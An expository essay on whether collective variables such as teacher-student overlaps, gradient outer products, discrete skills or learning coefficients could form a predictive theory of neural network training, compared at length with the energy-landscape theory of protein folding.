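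Two networks can also solve the same task with the same spectra but different features. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 113. If we give each number $a$ the input and output weights that belonged to $2a$, the network still adds correctly, because $2a + 2b = 2c$ exactly when $a + b = c$. Every frequency it uses doubles, but its singular values stay the same.

A spectrum doesn't always measure the amount of learning. Thamm and colleagues point out that a student that perfectly copies a teacher with random weights can still have a spectrum that looks completely random. Defilippis and colleagues can calculate the error from the spectrum only because their theory also establishes that the student's outliers line up with the teacher's strongest directions. Rotating only the student would raise its error without changing its spectrum. The correlations in published models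 probably also depend on ordinary training having already pointed the leading singular vectors in useful directions.

Researchers have to examine a layer's singular vectors, and usually data as well, to find out which directions it has learned. Staats and colleagues compared the singular vectors of language models with the main directions in which each layer's inputs vary. In one BERT matrix with 768 input dimensions, many vectors with singular values outside the Marchenko–Pastur range had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with one of those directions, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Vectors with singular values inside the range had much less overlap. This comparison locates directions that the layer treats specially, but it doesn't show what each one represents.

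## Could learned features be the variables of a higher-level theory?

A theory of what networks learn needs variables that record which features a network has and whose present values predict their later values. Physicists found such variables for small networks that learn from a known teacher. Researchers have proposed several candidates for language models, but none yet has equations that predict how it will develop.

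### Variables that predict their own future

Order parameters are one kind of collective variable, and the density of a gas is another. A list of such variables, $u$, is closed if it obeys an equation of the form

$$\frac{du}{dt} = F(u),$$

with no reference to the detail that the list leaves out. The magnetization $m$ is closed in a magnet where every atom interacts equally with all the others. In suitable units of time,

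$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -m + \tanh\!\Bigl(\frac{Jm+h}{T}\Bigr).$$

In a flat sheet of atoms, where only neighbors interact, $m$ is not closed. Suppose a quarter of the atoms in a cold sheet point down. If they are scattered singly, each is surrounded by atoms that point up and soon flips. If they form one large block, only the atoms at its edge flip easily, and the block shrinks slowly. Both sheets start with $m = 0.5$, but $m$ rises faster in the first.

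Adding variables sometimes solves the problem. Air density at one moment doesn't determine which way a sound wave is moving, but density and velocity together do, and for weak, long waves they obey closed equations. This works because collisions conserve mass and momentum. A long density wave can fade only as molecules travel across it, while most other details of their motion settle within a few collisions. Neural networks have no obvious equivalent of these conserved quantities.

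Zhang and colleagues point out that even a network's errors and its neural tangent kernel together aren't closed in general. A network with three weights in a row is enough to show this. Let its output be $f = abc$, with one training example whose input is 1, and let $e$ be the error. The kernel is $M = a^2b^2 + b^2c^2 + a^2c^2$, and gradient descent gives

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -Me, \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = -4ef\,S, \qquad S = a^2+b^2+c^2.$$

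A network with squared weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 1 has the same output (1/6) and kernel (13/36) as one with squared weights of 1/9, 1/2 and 1/2. But the sum of the squared weights, $S$, is 1.33 in the first and 1.11 in the second, so the first network's kernel changes 20 percent faster. If $S$ is added to the list of variables, their equations form a closed system, because $dS/dt = -6ef$ depends only on the error $e$ and the output $f$.

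*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (2022) turns this procedure into a theorem about networks with many inputs. One starts with a quantity of interest, finds which other quantities its equation depends on, and adds them to the list until, in the limit, the equations involve only quantities on the list. According to the paper, the choice of quantities is more open-ended for tasks with less structure.

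### A student that learns from a teacher

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, found a closed list for a student network that learns to imitate a teacher. The student has $K$ hidden units with incoming weights $w_i$, the teacher has $M$ units with weights $w^*_n$, and each network adds up its units' outputs. The inputs are $N$ independent random numbers, with a new example at every step. The variables are overlaps between units:

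$$Q_{ik} = w_i\cdot w_k, \qquad R_{in} = w_i\cdot w^*_n, \qquad T_{nm} = w^*_n\cdot w^*_m.$$

$R$ measures how closely each student unit resembles each teacher unit, $Q$ compares the student's units with each other, and $T$ describes the teacher and never changes. The equations for these quantities form a closed system for three reasons.

1. The signal entering each unit is a sum over $N$ inputs, so for large $N$ the signals in both networks are jointly Gaussian.
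2. The overlaps are the variances and covariances of these signals, and they determine the Gaussian distribution completely.
3. The average change in an overlap during a training step depends only on the signals, so it is a function of the overlaps alone.

Measuring time $t$ as the number of examples divided by $N$, the equations have the form

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = F(Q,R,T), \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = G(Q,R,T).$$

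In *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla write out both functions for S-shaped units. The overlaps also give the error on new inputs. With 1,000 inputs and three units in each network, 15 changing overlaps replace 3,000 weights.

The averaging runs over the inputs, as in the work of Barbier and colleagues, so units don't have to share roles. With three teacher units at right angles, the student soon reaches a plateau where its units are nearly interchangeable. It has learned what the teacher units have in common but not yet how they differ. In the limit of small steps, all the entries of $Q$ on the plateau are $1/(2K-1) = 0.2$ and all the entries of $R$ are $1/\sqrt{K(2K-1)} = 0.26$. The error there is 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero.

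The plateau is unstable. If one student unit is slightly closer to one teacher unit than to the others, the difference grows exponentially, by a factor of $e$ in a time of

$$\frac{\pi}{2K\eta}\,(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2},$$

which is about 217 for $K = 3$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1. Saad and Solla started with overlaps of at most $10^{-12}$, which need about 28 such periods to grow to order one. An initial difference of 0.01 would need about five. Eventually each student unit matches a different teacher unit, and the error falls to zero. If the initial overlaps with the teacher are exactly zero, the equations keep the student on the plateau forever, as *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) notes.

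A statistical theory can track how individual units specialize. It also predicts from the initial overlaps which student unit will copy which teacher unit. This prediction is fragile in a finite network, because random training errors can be as large as the differences between the initial overlaps.

*Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) extends the equations to networks whose output weights are also trained, and *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) uses the same kind of overlaps to study ReLU networks. The derivation is restrictive, however, because it assumes very many inputs and enough data to use each example only once, as *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019) explains. *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets* (Coolen and Saad, 2000) studies training sets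 proportional in size to the number of inputs. In that case, the signals are no longer Gaussian, and the particular examples in the set affect training much as the fixed random interactions in a spin glass affect its atoms.

The overlaps in $R$ also require a known teacher. Nobody has the weights of a teacher network that generates English text, so theorists of realistic networks have to find variables another way.

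### The average gradient outer product

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a variable that one can compute for any layer. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $h_\mu$ is its input on training example $\mu$, they conjecture that

$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^P \nabla f(h_\mu)\,\nabla f(h_\mu)^\top.$$

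The left side measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction of its input. The right side, the average gradient outer product, measures how much the network's output changes when the input moves in that direction.

For the staircase target $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, the matrix on the right has 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal for the three relevant inputs and zeros everywhere else. For $x_1 + x_2x_3 + x_4x_5x_6$, it has six ones on its diagonal. The matrix therefore distinguishes two targets that a symmetric kernel treats alike. But it can't distinguish $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ from $x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$. Both give four ones, because the matrix shows which inputs matter but not how they combine.

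Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two sides. A later version of the work, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, reports supporting evidence from transformers, convolutional networks and recurrent networks. The matrix can also be used to predict a trained network's behavior. In a network that detected lipstick in photographs with 90.8 percent accuracy, it indicated that the network relied on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2.

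These tests compare two properties of a network at the same moment. The conjecture resembles the ideal gas law, which relates pressure to temperature but doesn't predict how the temperature will change. For the early part of training, *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) derives how the relation develops from simple statistics of the inputs and labels. Over longer times, the matrix probably leaves out too much. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) shows that different internal states of a layer can produce the same small mismatch between the two sides. According to Zhang and colleagues, it also shows that gradient descent doesn't remove the mismatch without some additional mechanism.

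The relation can also fail at the end of training. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) call it an educated guess and construct a counterexample with the target $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. Nearly all the training inputs are the point $(1,1,0,0)$, where the output depends slightly on $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not at all on $x_3$ and $x_4$. That point dominates the average gradient. But the network must learn the much larger term $x_3x_4$ to fit the rare other inputs, and its weights mostly represent that term. The cosine similarity between the two sides of the relation was below 0.068.

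Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive a replacement from the fact that the gradient is zero when training converges. With weight decay of strength $\omega$,

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{P\omega}\sum_{\mu=1}^P \nabla_h \ell_\mu\, h_\mu^\top.$$

In the counterexample, this equation gave a similarity of 0.994. Its two sides are equal at convergence, but in image classifiers they had a low correlation for most of training. The equation therefore describes where training can stop but doesn't explain how a network gets there.

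In a different learning algorithm, the "recursive feature machine", each gradient matrix does determine the next for a given training set. The algorithm fits a kernel method to the data, computes the matrix, uses it to rescale the inputs and repeats. It reproduces delayed generalization on modular addition, and on 120 tabular datasets it averaged 85.1 percent accuracy, compared with 83.7 percent for the same kernel without feature learning. However, each update requires the whole training set as well as the current matrix, so the algorithm is a way to learn features rather than a short description of how a neural network learns them.

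### Skills that a network has or lacks

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, describe a network by a list of discrete skills, which they call quanta. Each skill is either present or absent. They assume that networks learn the most frequently used skills first and that the $k$-th skill is useful on a fraction $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of examples. If every missing skill costs the same when it is needed, a network with the first $n$ skills has an excess loss of

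$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}.$$

The sum is the same as the one for a kernel's unlearned modes, with skills in place of eigenfunctions. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is $\alpha$. If each takes a fixed number of relevant examples to learn, the exponent for data is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

The model worked on data designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 tasks, each of which was to compute the parity of three bits out of 100. The task frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly, at roughly the rates the model predicted.

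For language, Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha = 0.083$ from the losses of six Pythia models, which implies that skill frequencies should fall with a slope of −1.083. They then looked for skills by grouping 10,000 tokens on which the smallest model's loss had similar gradients. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. Small errors in a slope matter as much here as they do for a kernel's spectrum. Halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters if $\alpha = 0.083$, but only 18 times as many if $\alpha = 0.24$, the value that corresponds to a slope of −1.24. The measurement is too imprecise to give the theory much support. The loss on most tokens also improved at several model sizes rather than one, so under the theory a typical token would have to depend on many skills.

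The model is closed because it assumes that the number of skills learned determines both the loss and which skill is learned next. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, let skills depend on each other. Their state is the set $I$ of skills that the network already has. Of the skills within reach, it next acquires the one with the largest ratio

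$$\frac{p_q}{\kappa_q(I)},$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that need skill $q$ and $\kappa_q(I)$ is the difficulty of learning it from the present set. Suppose a tenth of the examples need skill A, which has a difficulty of 1, and a fifth need skill B, which has a difficulty of 4 without A and 1 with it. The network learns A first, because 0.10 is more than 0.05, and B's ratio then rises to 0.20.

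This is an explicit closed equation, and it made correct predictions for artificial tasks built from parities. Networks learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. When simple and composite tasks were about equally common, they learned the simple ones first. When composite tasks were five times as common, they learned most of the composite ones first, apparently by shortcuts. The measured exponents for model size were within 6 percent of the predicted values, and those for data were within 27 percent.

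The difficulty $\kappa$ is the weak point because it depends on the weights as well as on the list of finished skills. In the modular addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the wave mechanism grew for thousands of passes through the data before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. So two networks could both be counted as lacking a skill even though one had nearly completed it.

Minniti and colleagues also recovered 13 candidate skills from a three-layer transformer that had learned to turn numerals into English words. A simplified model built from these skills agreed with the transformer on 84.7 percent of predictions. But they extracted the skills from checkpoints of a finished run and have not yet tested the method on natural language.

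### The local learning coefficient and susceptibilities

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes a solution by how many nearby weight settings are almost as good. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of settings near a solution whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then for small $\epsilon$

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from possible logarithmic factors. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the volume is the area of a disk, $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and the second weight has no effect, the volume is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. A smaller coefficient means a simpler solution, in the sense that fewer weights need precise values.

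With $P$ examples, Bayesian inference favors the solution with the lowest value of approximately

$$P L + \lambda \ln P.$$

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a coefficient 10 higher. The formula favors the simple solution up to about 9,100 examples and the complex one after that. The loss and coefficient of each solution are therefore enough to predict a transition. But researchers have to know both solutions already, and the formula only gives the balance between them at equilibrium, so it doesn't predict the path that gradient descent takes.

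A related quantity, the susceptibility, gives more detail about structure. In a magnet it is the change in magnetization per unit of outside field, and at equilibrium one can compute it from random fluctuations without applying a field. The token maps of Wang and colleagues use a counterpart for each attention head $C$ and each token $y$ in a context $x$:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\bigr].$$

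The covariance is over random weights near the trained ones. $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss when only the weights of head $C$ vary, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction.

Wang and colleagues' maps of a two-layer transformer showed its known induction heads developing during training. The maps also showed a previously unnoticed group of spaces and line breaks, which the researchers call the "spacing fin" and link to counting spaces. But they computed the maps from saved checkpoints, and they give no equation for calculating the map at step 9,000 from the one at step 900.

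### Renormalization

Renormalization offers a way to find the variables instead of guessing them. Physicists remove the finest details of a system, work out how the remaining parts interact and repeat. In a chain of atoms with interaction strength $k = J/T$ between neighbors, removing every other atom leaves a chain with a new strength $k'$:

$$\tanh k' = (\tanh k)^2.$$

Starting from $k = 1$, $\tanh k$ falls from 0.76 to 0.58, 0.34 and 0.11 over three rounds. The interaction fades at larger scales, so a long chain doesn't magnetize without an outside field. The equation is closed in scale rather than in time. In most systems, each round also creates new kinds of interaction, but many of these shrink. Physicists keep the ones that grow, which they call relevant.

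Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to apply this idea to trained networks. They compare it to enlarging the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. A feature for scientists may then split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, much as finer resolution separates quantities that had looked identical. However, each interpretability method has its own definition of relevance and its own definition of scale, such as a number of clusters or a cutoff on eigenvalues. Greenspan and colleagues hope to clarify, among other problems, when such a scale matches the scales that the network itself uses.

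Dictionary size, at least, doesn't behave like a physical scale. Peng and colleagues predicted that a broad feature that splits into narrower ones in a medium-sized dictionary should reappear alongside them in a larger one, and they found such cases in two text-embedding models. In physics, the coarse description follows from the fine one, and physicists don't add it back as an extra variable. Researchers still lack an equation for deriving how features interact at one scale from their interactions at a finer one.

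### Features without an agreed definition

Each of these candidates assumes a different definition of "feature": a direction that affects the output, a skill, a group of tokens that depend on the same heads, or an entry in a dictionary. Dmitry and Lauren call the field's use of the word "a mess".

Peng and colleagues define features more precisely, as the atoms whose sparse sums make up a model's activity. They prove that if each input activates at most $k$ atoms and the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that describes the activity exactly must use at least $2k$ directions for some inputs. This would make the features a property of the model rather than of the method that finds them. But the theory describes a finished model and doesn't cover how its features develop.

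Learned features also depend on the training data, whereas a physicist can define magnetization before choosing a piece of iron and use the same definition for nickel. Features can depend on the learning method too. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained two versions of the recursive feature machine on the same half of an addition table. Both reached perfect accuracy on the other half, but they transformed the inputs differently.

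One reply is that a theory of the data would supply the variables. It did so in every case above where closed equations predicted successfully. Saad and Solla knew the teacher, and Minniti and colleagues knew which parities made up each task. Knowing the data's structure also helps in practice. Minniti and colleagues wrote a short program for naming numbers, turned its subroutines into 20 skills, and used a model built from those skills to guide the training of an ordinary transformer. The transformer's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 94.7 percent.

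For natural language, nobody can write such a program. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about a theory of deep learning, acknowledge that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". Cagnetta and colleagues predict scaling exponents from two statistics of text, which is a start, but those statistics don't identify any features. A theory of language detailed enough to list the skills behind good prediction would itself be a major part of the explanation researchers want.

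Researchers could test whether a proposed set of variables is closed even without such a theory. They would take two networks with the same values of the variables but different weights, train both further on the same text and compare how the variables change. As a control, they would train several copies of one network on the same text in different orders. If the variables diverge faster between the two networks than between the copies, the variables leave out something that affects learning.

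## How did protein folding get a statistical theory of an organized system?

Protein folding shows that a statistical theory can describe a system whose parts evolution has adjusted one by one. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually has to fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, its native structure, to function. To explain how the chain reaches this shape, physicists averaged over the vast number of wrong shapes and treated the right one separately. They could test the explanation because experiments reveal the native structure without relying on folding theory, whereas researchers have no such independent measurement of what a language model has learned.

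### Levinthal's puzzle

A protein can't find its native structure by trying every shape. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a protein of 150 amino acids. Even with its angles specified only to about a tenth of a radian, it would have $10^{300}$ possible configurations. But proteins fold within seconds, so they can try at most about $10^8$ of them.

The same problem arises with a much cruder description of the chain. In *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues allow each amino acid in a chain of 100 only two positions. The chain then has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, conformations. Trying them all at one per picosecond would take $10^{18}$ seconds, or more than ten billion years.

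This calculation assumes that the chain is equally likely to visit every conformation. Bryngelson and colleagues compare the assumption to a flat golf course with a single hole, and point out that the same reasoning would prove that crystals can't form. If the chain could set each amino acid separately and keep every correct choice, 200 attempts would be enough. Real amino acids affect each other, so folding isn't that easy, but any tendency to keep correct pieces greatly shortens the search.

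Levinthal suggested that nearby amino acids quickly form stable local structures, which guide how the rest of the chain folds. He also doubted that a random sequence of 150 amino acids would fold into a unique shape, and later theory supported that doubt.

### Why a random chain gets stuck

In *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*, Bryngelson and Wolynes (1987) used the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida had developed for spin glasses, to describe the wrong shapes. The argument for a chain with a random sequence goes as follows.

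1. In a compact chain, many pairs of amino acids touch. Some of these contacts lower the energy and others raise it. By the central limit theorem, the total energy of a conformation therefore follows a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\bar E$ and standard deviation $\Delta E$.
2. Turning the chain at one amino acid brings very different parts of it together. The model therefore treats the energies of different conformations as independent.
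3. If there are $e^{S_0}$ conformations in total, the number near energy $E$ is roughly $e^{S(E)}$, where

$$S(E) = S_0 - \frac{(E-\bar E)^2}{2\,\Delta E^2}.$$

$S$ is the entropy, with temperature measured in units of energy. It falls to zero at

$$E_g = \bar E - \Delta E\sqrt{2S_0},$$

so a random chain is unlikely to have any conformation much below this energy. The temperature at which the chain gets there follows from the thermodynamic rule $1/T = dS/dE$. This rule gives $E = \bar E - \Delta E^2/T$, and substituting that into the formula for the entropy gives

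$$S(T) = S_0 - \frac{\Delta E^2}{2T^2}, \qquad T_g = \frac{\Delta E}{\sqrt{2S_0}}.$$

At the glass temperature $T_g$, the chain runs out of entropy and freezes into one of its few lowest conformations.

Wolynes, Onuchic and Thirumalai (1995), in *Navigating the Folding Routes*, estimate that an unfolded chain of 60 amino acids has about ten conformations per amino acid, or $10^{60}$ in all. Once the chain has collapsed into a compact blob and partly formed helices, its entropy is only about 0.6 per amino acid, according to Ferreiro, Komives and Wolynes (2013), in *Frustration in Biomolecules*. The total entropy $S_0$ is then 36, which leaves about $4\times10^{15}$ conformations. If $\Delta E$ is 8.5, the glass temperature is 1.0 and the lowest conformation lies about 72 units below the average energy.

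A random chain has other conformations with energies close to its lowest. In this example, the model predicts about 20 conformations within three units of the lowest energy, and their shapes are mostly unrelated. To move between them, the chain must break many favorable contacts, which takes a very long time at low temperature. Bryngelson and Wolynes note that in a solution of identical frozen chains, each chain has a definite shape, but the shapes differ from chain to chain.

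A chain made from a single type of amino acid fails for another reason. Parra, Komives and colleagues (2025), in *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine*, explain that nearly all its compact shapes have similar energies, so it has no preferred shape. A chain needs varied amino acids to have one, but a random mixture produces conflicts.

### What selection has to change

Natural proteins have sequences in which these conflicts are unusually weak. Bryngelson and Wolynes called this the principle of minimal frustration. In their model, every contact in the native structure has a lower energy than the average random contact. The native structure's energy can then be well below $E_g$, although the energies of the wrong shapes still follow the random energy model.

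The folding temperature $T_f$ is the temperature at which a protein is equally likely to be folded or misfolded. The native structure counts as one state with energy $E_N$, while the misfolded shapes have the advantage of numbers. Setting their free energies equal gives

$$\bar E - E_N = T_f S_0 + \frac{\Delta E^2}{2T_f}.$$

Dividing by the depth of the lowest random conformation turns this into a formula for the ratio of the two temperatures:

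$$\frac{\bar E - E_N}{\bar E - E_g} = \frac12\left(\frac{T_f}{T_g} + \frac{T_g}{T_f}\right).$$

Suppose the native structure of the 60-unit chain lies 80 units below the average, compared with 72 for the lowest random conformation. The left side is then 1.11, and the solution is $T_f/T_g = 1.6$. An energy only 11 percent deeper lets the chain fold at a temperature 60 percent above the one at which it would freeze. Between the two temperatures, the native structure is stable and the chain can still escape wrong shapes. For a typical random chain, $T_f/T_g$ is about 1, so the chain can hardly move by the time its lowest conformation becomes stable.

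Onuchic, Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes (1997), in *Theory of Protein Folding*, note that the ratio doesn't depend on the length of the chain, because $S_0$, $\Delta E^2$ and the energy gap all grow in proportion to it. But finding a suitable sequence by chance gets much harder with length. In the random energy model, about one random 60-unit sequence in 100,000 has a conformation as deep as the one in the example. Among sequences twice as long, fewer than one in 100 million do. Random sequences succeed more often in simplified simulations of short chains, but most still fail. In one such simulation, reported in Science Media's *Physics And The Messy World Of Proteins*, about 15 percent folded reliably.

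Because native contacts are favorable on average, the energy tends to fall as more of them form. Physicists call this kind of energy landscape a funnel. A useful order parameter is $Q$, the fraction of native contacts formed. For a 60-unit helical protein, Wolynes and colleagues estimate that $Q$ is about one quarter in the collapsed blob. A modest barrier slows folding when $Q$ is around three fifths, and the chain may get caught in particular misfolded shapes when $Q$ is about three quarters.

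Most of the folding process is self-averaging, since the chain can take many routes and a few statistical quantities describe them all. Near the end few routes are left and the details depend on the particular sequence, so the theory is most general while the protein is still disorganized. Onuchic and colleagues think the sequence-dependent late stages explain much of the confusing variety in early experiments.

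### How researchers tested the theory

Simulations allow the most direct test, because researchers choose the forces. Ferreiro and colleagues describe a study of 27-bead chains, for which a computer can list all 103,346 of the most compact shapes. Sequences with a larger energy gap relative to the spread of energies folded faster and had a sharper transition. In *Energy Landscape of a Model Protein*, removing the conflicts from a simulated chain got rid of its deep traps and left a funnel.

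The ratio $T_f/T_g$ is hard to measure for real proteins. Onuchic and colleagues cite heat measurements on a dense sample of the plant protein legumin, which unfolded at about 410 kelvin and, once unfolded, became glassy at about 320 kelvin, a ratio of 1.3. They expect the ratio to be higher for single proteins in water. An estimate from the motions of collapsed helical proteins gave 1.6, the value in the example above, but Ferreiro and colleagues call that estimate "quite crude".

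Structure-based models provide a more indirect test of minimal frustration. Researchers start with a protein's measured native structure and make only its contacts attractive, which gives the model a perfect funnel by construction. According to *The Energy Landscapes of Repeat-Containing Proteins*, these models often predict which parts of a protein fold first, whether it pauses at an intermediate stage and how two copies join together. *Discrete Kinetic Models from Funneled Energy Landscape Simulations* adds that they generally agree with experiments qualitatively and often quantitatively. If real proteins had many strong wrong contacts, models without any should fail more often.

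Experimenters can examine the barrier itself by changing one amino acid at a time. They measure how much the change slows folding and how much it destabilizes the native structure, then compare the two:

$$\varphi = \frac{T\,\ln(k/k')}{\Delta G - \Delta G'}.$$

Here $k$ is the folding rate, $\Delta G$ is the stability, and the primes mark the altered protein. A $\varphi$ near 1 means the amino acid has already made its native contacts at the barrier, and a $\varphi$ near 0 means it hasn't. If a change lowers the stability by $2T$ and makes folding 2.7 times slower, $\varphi$ is 0.5.

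Wolynes and colleagues cite Alan Fersht's experiments on a small protein, chymotrypsin inhibitor, in which different amino acids were between 30 and 70 percent folded at the barrier. This fits a broad collection of half-folded shapes better than a single obligatory intermediate. Ferreiro and colleagues argue that such experiments also support the theory because changing an amino acid usually changes folding rate and stability together. If proteins often got caught in misfolded traps, changing an amino acid would also strengthen or weaken the traps, and the folding rate would change unpredictably.

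However, the agreement doesn't show how much frustration remains. Ferreiro and colleagues note that models with no frustration fit the rates so well that these experiments can't determine the glass temperature.

### Folding rates and the shape of the protein

The fastest simple proteins fold a million times faster than the slowest, as Plaxco, Simons and colleagues (2000) report in *Topology, Stability, Sequence, and Length*. Two years earlier, Plaxco, Simons and Baker (1998), in *Contact Order, Transition State Placement and the Refolding Rates of Single Domain Proteins*, had found that a simple property of the native structure accounts for much of this variation. The relative contact order is the average distance along the chain between amino acids that touch, divided by the chain's length:

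$$\mathrm{CO} = \frac{1}{LN}\sum_{\text{contacts}} |i-j|,$$

where $L$ is the number of amino acids and $N$ the number of contacts. A 100-unit protein whose contacts are on average 12 places apart has a contact order of 0.12. Helices have low values because most of their contacts are only a few places apart.

Plaxco and colleagues compared several properties with the logarithm of the folding rate in 12 unrelated proteins.

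| Property | Strength of correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Relative contact order | 0.81 | 0.001 |
| Share of helix | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Length | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Stability | 0.13 | 0.68 |

Proteins with mostly local contacts folded faster, and contact order accounted for about two thirds of the variation in speed. This makes sense on a smooth funnel, because bringing together distant parts of a chain loses more entropy, and without strong traps that loss largely determines the barrier. Paci, Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues (2005), in *Transition State Contact Orders Correlate with Protein Folding Rates*, used measured $\varphi$ values to reconstruct the half-folded shapes of ten proteins. The contact order of these shapes correlated with the folding rate about as well as the native contact order did. Faísca, Travasso and colleagues (2012), in *Why Do Protein Folding Rates Correlate with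 Metrics of Native Topology?*, found in simulations that, for proteins with a high contact order, the contact order at the barrier closely mirrors the native one.

But theorists hadn't agreed on this result beforehand. Plaxco and colleagues describe two camps, one of which expected proteins with mostly distant contacts to fold faster. Several theoretical studies, including some by the landscape theorists, had also suggested that stability would strongly affect the rate. It does among versions of the same protein or for the same protein in different solutions, but the 12 unrelated proteins showed no such relation. *Folding of a LysM Domain* reports that contact order fails for short chains and for large proteins that fold in several stages.

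### Predicting the structure itself

All these tests took the native structure as given. Landscape theory also contributed a method for predicting it from the sequence. If a natural protein has a large energy gap, one can adjust the energies in a model until known native structures lie as far as possible below the wrong ones. *Learning to Fold Proteins Using Energy Landscape Theory* (2013) describes how to learn energies this way from a database of known structures. But *Transferable Coarse-Grained Potential for De Novo Protein Folding and Design* notes that, in realistic models, leftover frustration often prevented researchers from finding the native structure consistently.

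Structure prediction became highly accurate with AlphaFold, a neural network whose method Google DeepMind published in 2021. Parra and colleagues trace its lineage to a 1989 method by Mark Friedrichs and Peter Wolynes, which treated structure prediction as a memory task for a neural network. AlphaFold learned from known structures and the sequences of related proteins. It predicts the final structure but not how the chain folds into it.

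Some other prediction programs do produce a series of intermediate shapes. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* tested these series on 79 proteins with known folding rates. If a series resembled real folding, the point in it at which the protein folds should be related to the measured rate, but for most of the programs it wasn't. Accurate structure prediction therefore doesn't require a correct account of folding. Landscape theory can explain why a protein folds reliably without being able to predict its structure.

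### How far the comparison with networks goes

Folding theory meets the standard that Krakauer and colleagues set for a simpler description of an adapted system. It identifies a global property, that the native shape has much lower energy than the wrong shapes, and the mechanism that produces it, natural selection. Very different sequences can share this property. Onuchic and colleagues compare a pig enzyme with its counterparts in single-celled archaea. The proteins have essentially the same structure, although only 15 to 20 percent of their amino acids match.

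Parra and colleagues compare proteins with John Hopfield's memory networks. The connections in such a network store patterns of activity, much as a protein's sequence encodes its native structure. When the network receives part of a pattern, its units settle into the complete one, as a chain settles into its fold. If the network stores far too many patterns, it freezes, like a random chain, into a state that resembles none of them. In this comparison, training corresponds to evolution because both set the interactions. They add that evolution does this by selection over many generations, while an individual protein learns very little.

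*Doing the impossible* (2018) instead compares training to folding. The weights correspond to the shape of the protein chain and the loss to its energy. The paper suggests that the loss has funnel-like regions, which let training follow a path through relatively few dimensions. The training data would then correspond to the amino acid sequence, since the data determine the shape of the loss landscape.

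One can take this second comparison further, although what follows is inference and not an established theory.

1. Both cases have a random reference. The energies of wrong shapes follow a Gaussian distribution, and so do the outputs of a wide untrained network.
2. In both cases, something other than chance biases the outcome. Evolution selects sequences with strong native contacts, and training data favor some settings of the weights over others.
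3. Partial progress has to count. The staircase target resembles a funnel, because each input the network learns makes the next easier to find. A product of many inputs is closer to the golf course.

The comparison with neural networks is weakest on evidence. X-ray crystallography shows which amino acids touch in a native protein, so researchers can calculate $Q$ and contact order without assuming that folding theory is right. But researchers have no agreed list of a language model's features, and so no counterpart of $Q$ to track during training.

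Copies of a protein also reach nearly the same structure, whereas networks trained from different seeds can reach different solutions that work equally well. *Doing the impossible* describes many mostly equivalent minima. A theory of training would have to define progress towards a family of solutions, or predict which one a particular run will reach.

Small networks with a known solution are closer to the protein case. When a student network learns from a teacher, the overlap between their weights measures progress much as $Q$ does. For modular addition, researchers can track the parts of the wave method during training. To build the equivalent of a structure-based model, they could start from the finished algorithm, assume that every correct part lowers the loss, and predict the order in which the parts appear. If these predictions held across several tasks, they would suggest that training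 has few serious traps, even if no one could yet predict the algorithm itself.

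## Which predictions about a network's behaviour can these theories support?

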